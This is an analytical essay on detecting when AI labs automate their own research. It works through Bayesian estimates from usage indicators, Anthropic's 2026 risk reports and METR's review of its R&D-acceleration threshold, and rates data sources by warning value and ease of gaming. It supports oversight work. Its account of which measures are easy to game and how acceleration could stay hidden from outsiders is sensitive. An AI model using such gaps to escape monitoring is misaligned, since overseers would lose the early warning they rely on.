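Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab will automate a large part of its research in a given quarter. If it does, there is an 80% chance that token use will jump well above its trend. If it doesn't, there is still a 40% chance of a jump. Then in 1,000 such quarters:

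- The lab automates a large part of its research in 100, and tokens jump in 80 of them.
- It doesn't in the other 900, and tokens jump in 360 of them.

Tokens jump in 440 quarters, but automation is present in only 80 of them, or 18%. A jump therefore raises the observer's estimate of the probability of automation from 10% to 18%, which is probably enough to justify asking questions but not halting a training run.

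Suppose the observer also sees a jump in the share of long tasks that agents finish without help. Such a jump has a 70% chance of happening if the lab has automated its research and a 10% chance if it hasn't. It would occur in 56 of the 80 real cases and 36 of the 360 false alarms, so the probability that the lab has automated its research rises to 56/92, or 61%.

| What the observer sees | Probability of large-scale automation |
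|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| No jump in tokens | 4% |
| Tokens jump | 18% |
| Tokens and agent running time both jump | 20% |
| Tokens jump, but unassisted success doesn't | 7% |
| Tokens and unassisted success both jump | 61% |

Running time adds almost no evidence of automation because it tends to rise whenever token use does, whatever the reason. The example assumes that when token use jumps, running time has a 90% chance of jumping too if the lab has automated its research, and an 80% chance if it hasn't. A lab could therefore publish ten measures of agent activity and give outsiders little more information than if it had published one.

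The 61% depends on unassisted success being independent of token use in the quarters without automation, but a better model could raise both. If unassisted success jumped in 30% of the false alarms instead of 10%, the probability would be 34%.

The 40% chance of a false alarm is plausible. If Willison is right, access to a new model set off the summer's jump in agent spending at OpenAI. An observer who knew when that access began could discount much of the jump, so labs should publish such dates with their usage figures.

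Observers who start with different views may also still disagree after seeing the same data. Someone who initially gave automation a 1% chance would raise that to only 12% after seeing tokens and unassisted success both jump. Toner and colleagues similarly warned that new data might not settle the dispute over an intelligence explosion, because each side interprets the evidence with its own assumptions about how AI research works. It would help if both sides wrote down beforehand which results would change their minds.

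### Did Anthropic's warning threshold work?

Anthropic committed in advance to a threshold, and its 2026 risk reports show how hard it is to tell when a lab has crossed one.

Anthropic argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support this. The staff survey had weaknesses, and Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate it, and recommended that the company report more leading indicators.

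METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key domain since its release. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that has been in use for months, but it cannot give early warning because it is available only if the danger has not appeared.

According to SiliconANGLE, the August report stated that Anthropic had not yet reached its threshold, a doubling of the pace, but was less confident of this than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, reports that confidence fell because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. These tests were the leading indicator, and they stopped being informative at about the time the company most needed them.

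In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, but it was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had calculated 1.97 from one indicator, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

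METR was right about this. If the error in the 1.97 estimate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is fairly modest for a measurement of this kind, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance somewhat. Even so, a reader told only that the factor was below two would not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

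METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but its view that these models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold became public only 113 days after that date. Mowshowitz had already complained in August, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that even the one-month gap between the coverage date and publication now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

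People inside the company knew much sooner. Chan and Huamani report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow its work, nearly eight weeks before METR published its findings. By early November, Anthropic had warned investors that it was close to the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

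Some of the slowness comes from the threshold's second condition, that AI is plausibly the cause. Estimating the pace takes a series of scores, but METR was still substantially uncertain about attributing it to AI after months of access. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June essay on AI building itself gave no breakdown of how much recent improvement came from AI and how much from compute, data and human research. However, dropping the condition would cause false alarms. The 90% speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 was close to a doubling, but AI agents contributed almost nothing to it.

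Two thresholds would be a sensible compromise. If the pace reached 1.5 times the old rate for any reason, the lab would have to bring in outside assessors. If it reached twice the old rate and AI was probably the cause, the lab would have to apply the precautions it had promised. Anthropic would have reached the first threshold by September, when it published an estimate of at least 1.5 in its own system card. Anthropic should also publish the probability that it has crossed each threshold, because a yes or no leaves out most of what it knows.

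### What would near-complete automation look like?

The most convincing sign would be several changes in the same few months:

- People step in less and less during tasks that last days, even as the tasks get harder.
- Agents choose which experiments to run and which projects to drop, and people rarely overrule them.
- Internal inference grows faster than the inference sold to customers, with no new model or idle hardware to explain it.

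It would be hard to explain all of these changes together without automation, though each one alone could have another cause. People may step in less because they have become careless, and internal inference may grow because staff have switched to a larger model.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reported this pattern by autumn 2026. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, its agents needed help with most two-to-four-hour tasks, and Anthropic's index rated no work as fully autonomous. The third sign is the hardest to check, because neither company has published data over time on its internal inference.

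A lab could also automate most of its research without producing the pattern. Planning uses few tokens, and approvals that nobody takes seriously can keep the count of human decisions high. Customer use might grow as fast as internal inference.

Automation could also begin in one small team. If 50 people in a research organisation of 2,000 handed all their work to agents, the average share of work done by agents across the organisation would rise by only 2.5 percentage points. But if that team found a better training method, it would benefit every model the company made. Usage figures for each team would show the change, although a lab might reasonably want to keep them confidential.

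Published forecasts suggest that the compute signal could be especially small. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, came with a compute forecast by Romeo Dean. In that forecast, the leading lab uses only about 6% of its compute at the end of 2027 to run about a million superintelligent AIs that think many times faster than humans. Most of the rest goes to training, experiments, generating data and serving customers.

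In the middle case of the rough estimate from OpenAI's spending, researchers' agents used about 0.7% of the company's compute in August 2026. Reaching Dean's 6% would take about three doublings. If total compute stayed the same, that would mean three months at monthly doubling, or nine months at the slower pace at which agent running time grew in the autumn. The two percentages are not closely comparable, because Dean assumes specialised chips and a much larger lab. Still, agents may never take up most of a lab's processors, so anyone waiting for that as a warning may never get one. The lab could easily see a shift of five percentage points in its own job records, but outsiders could not see it.

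The scenario's dates can also be used to measure progress. Mowshowitz judges that METR's twofold estimate puts Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. AI led about 1% of Anthropic's research tasks in February 2026 (the top of the company's range) and 26% in August. A straight line through these points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% near the end of 2027. An S-shaped (logistic) curve, which often describes the spread of a new technology, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027.

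The two curves give different values for November 2026, about 38% for the straight line and 67% for the S-curve. One more reading of the index, from the same judge and the same task list, would do a lot to show which curve is closer. It would also narrow the difference of about ten months between their dates for near-complete automation.

### Which sources are worth watching?

The ratings in this table are judgements about the data that labs and outsiders produced in 2026. A high warning value means that the measure would probably change early and that the change would be hard to explain without automation.

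| Source | Coverage | Delay | Reliability | Ease of gaming | Warning value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts and value at API prices | Most agent use at OpenAI | Weeks, at irregular intervals | Good as a count, poor as a guide to research | Easy | Low alone |
| Agent running time | OpenAI; a count of agents at Anthropic | About 3 weeks | Depends on the definition | Easy | Low alone |
| Share and volume of AI-written code | Mainly Anthropic | About a month | Good as a count, poor as a guide to research | Easy | Low, as the share is near its ceiling |
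| Experiments per researcher | Active experimenters at OpenAI | Weeks | Fair | Fairly easy | Low to medium |
| Tasks agents finish without help | Tasks OpenAI staff chose to delegate | Weeks | Fair; an AI judges success | Moderate | High |
| Share of research tasks AI leads | Anthropic | Weeks to 2 months | Fair; an AI judges the level | Moderate | High if monthly |
| Division of compute | One week at Anthropic | 2 months | Potentially good, if outsiders check the labels | Moderate | Medium; high with a long series |
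| Staff surveys | Staff who respond | Days to months | Poor | Easy | Low to medium |
| Company accounts and capital share | Whole company | 1 to 4 months | Good for totals | Hard | Low |
| Chip sales, contracts and data centres | Total capacity | Years ahead to 8 months behind | Fair | Hard | Low |
| Tests of public models | Released models | Until after release | Fair, but many tests saturate | Moderate | Medium |
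| Capability index with unreleased models | Nearly all of a lab's main models | Weeks, plus months to establish a trend | Fair | Moderate | Low; confirms an acceleration |
| Outside assessors inside a lab | One lab | A week, after 11 weeks of work | The best available | Hard | High if repeated |

The sources that are hardest to manipulate tend to give the least warning. A lab can't easily falsify its audited accounts, but its agents may have done months more work by the time the accounts appear. The best early signs in routine records are unassisted success and the share of tasks AI leads, but a lab's own AI judges both. Outside checks on a small sample of tasks each month would therefore be more useful than another measure of volume.

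Compute belongs alongside them. Wheatley quotes Anthropic describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Compute is rated medium because of the lack of data. A single week of data from July can't show whether internal inference is growing faster than sales.

Assessors can't work inside every lab all the time, so monthly figures that are easy to collect could determine when they go in. For example, a lab might have to admit them within two weeks if unassisted success on day-long tasks rose by 15 percentage points in a month, or if internal inference grew twice as fast as customer use for two months running. Regulators could adjust these thresholds by testing them on the labs' past records and counting the false alarms. The assessors would also need standing access and prior knowledge of the systems. METR's team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and if Cotra is right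 that simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year, an investigation that starts from nothing after each alarm would take about a fifth of that time.
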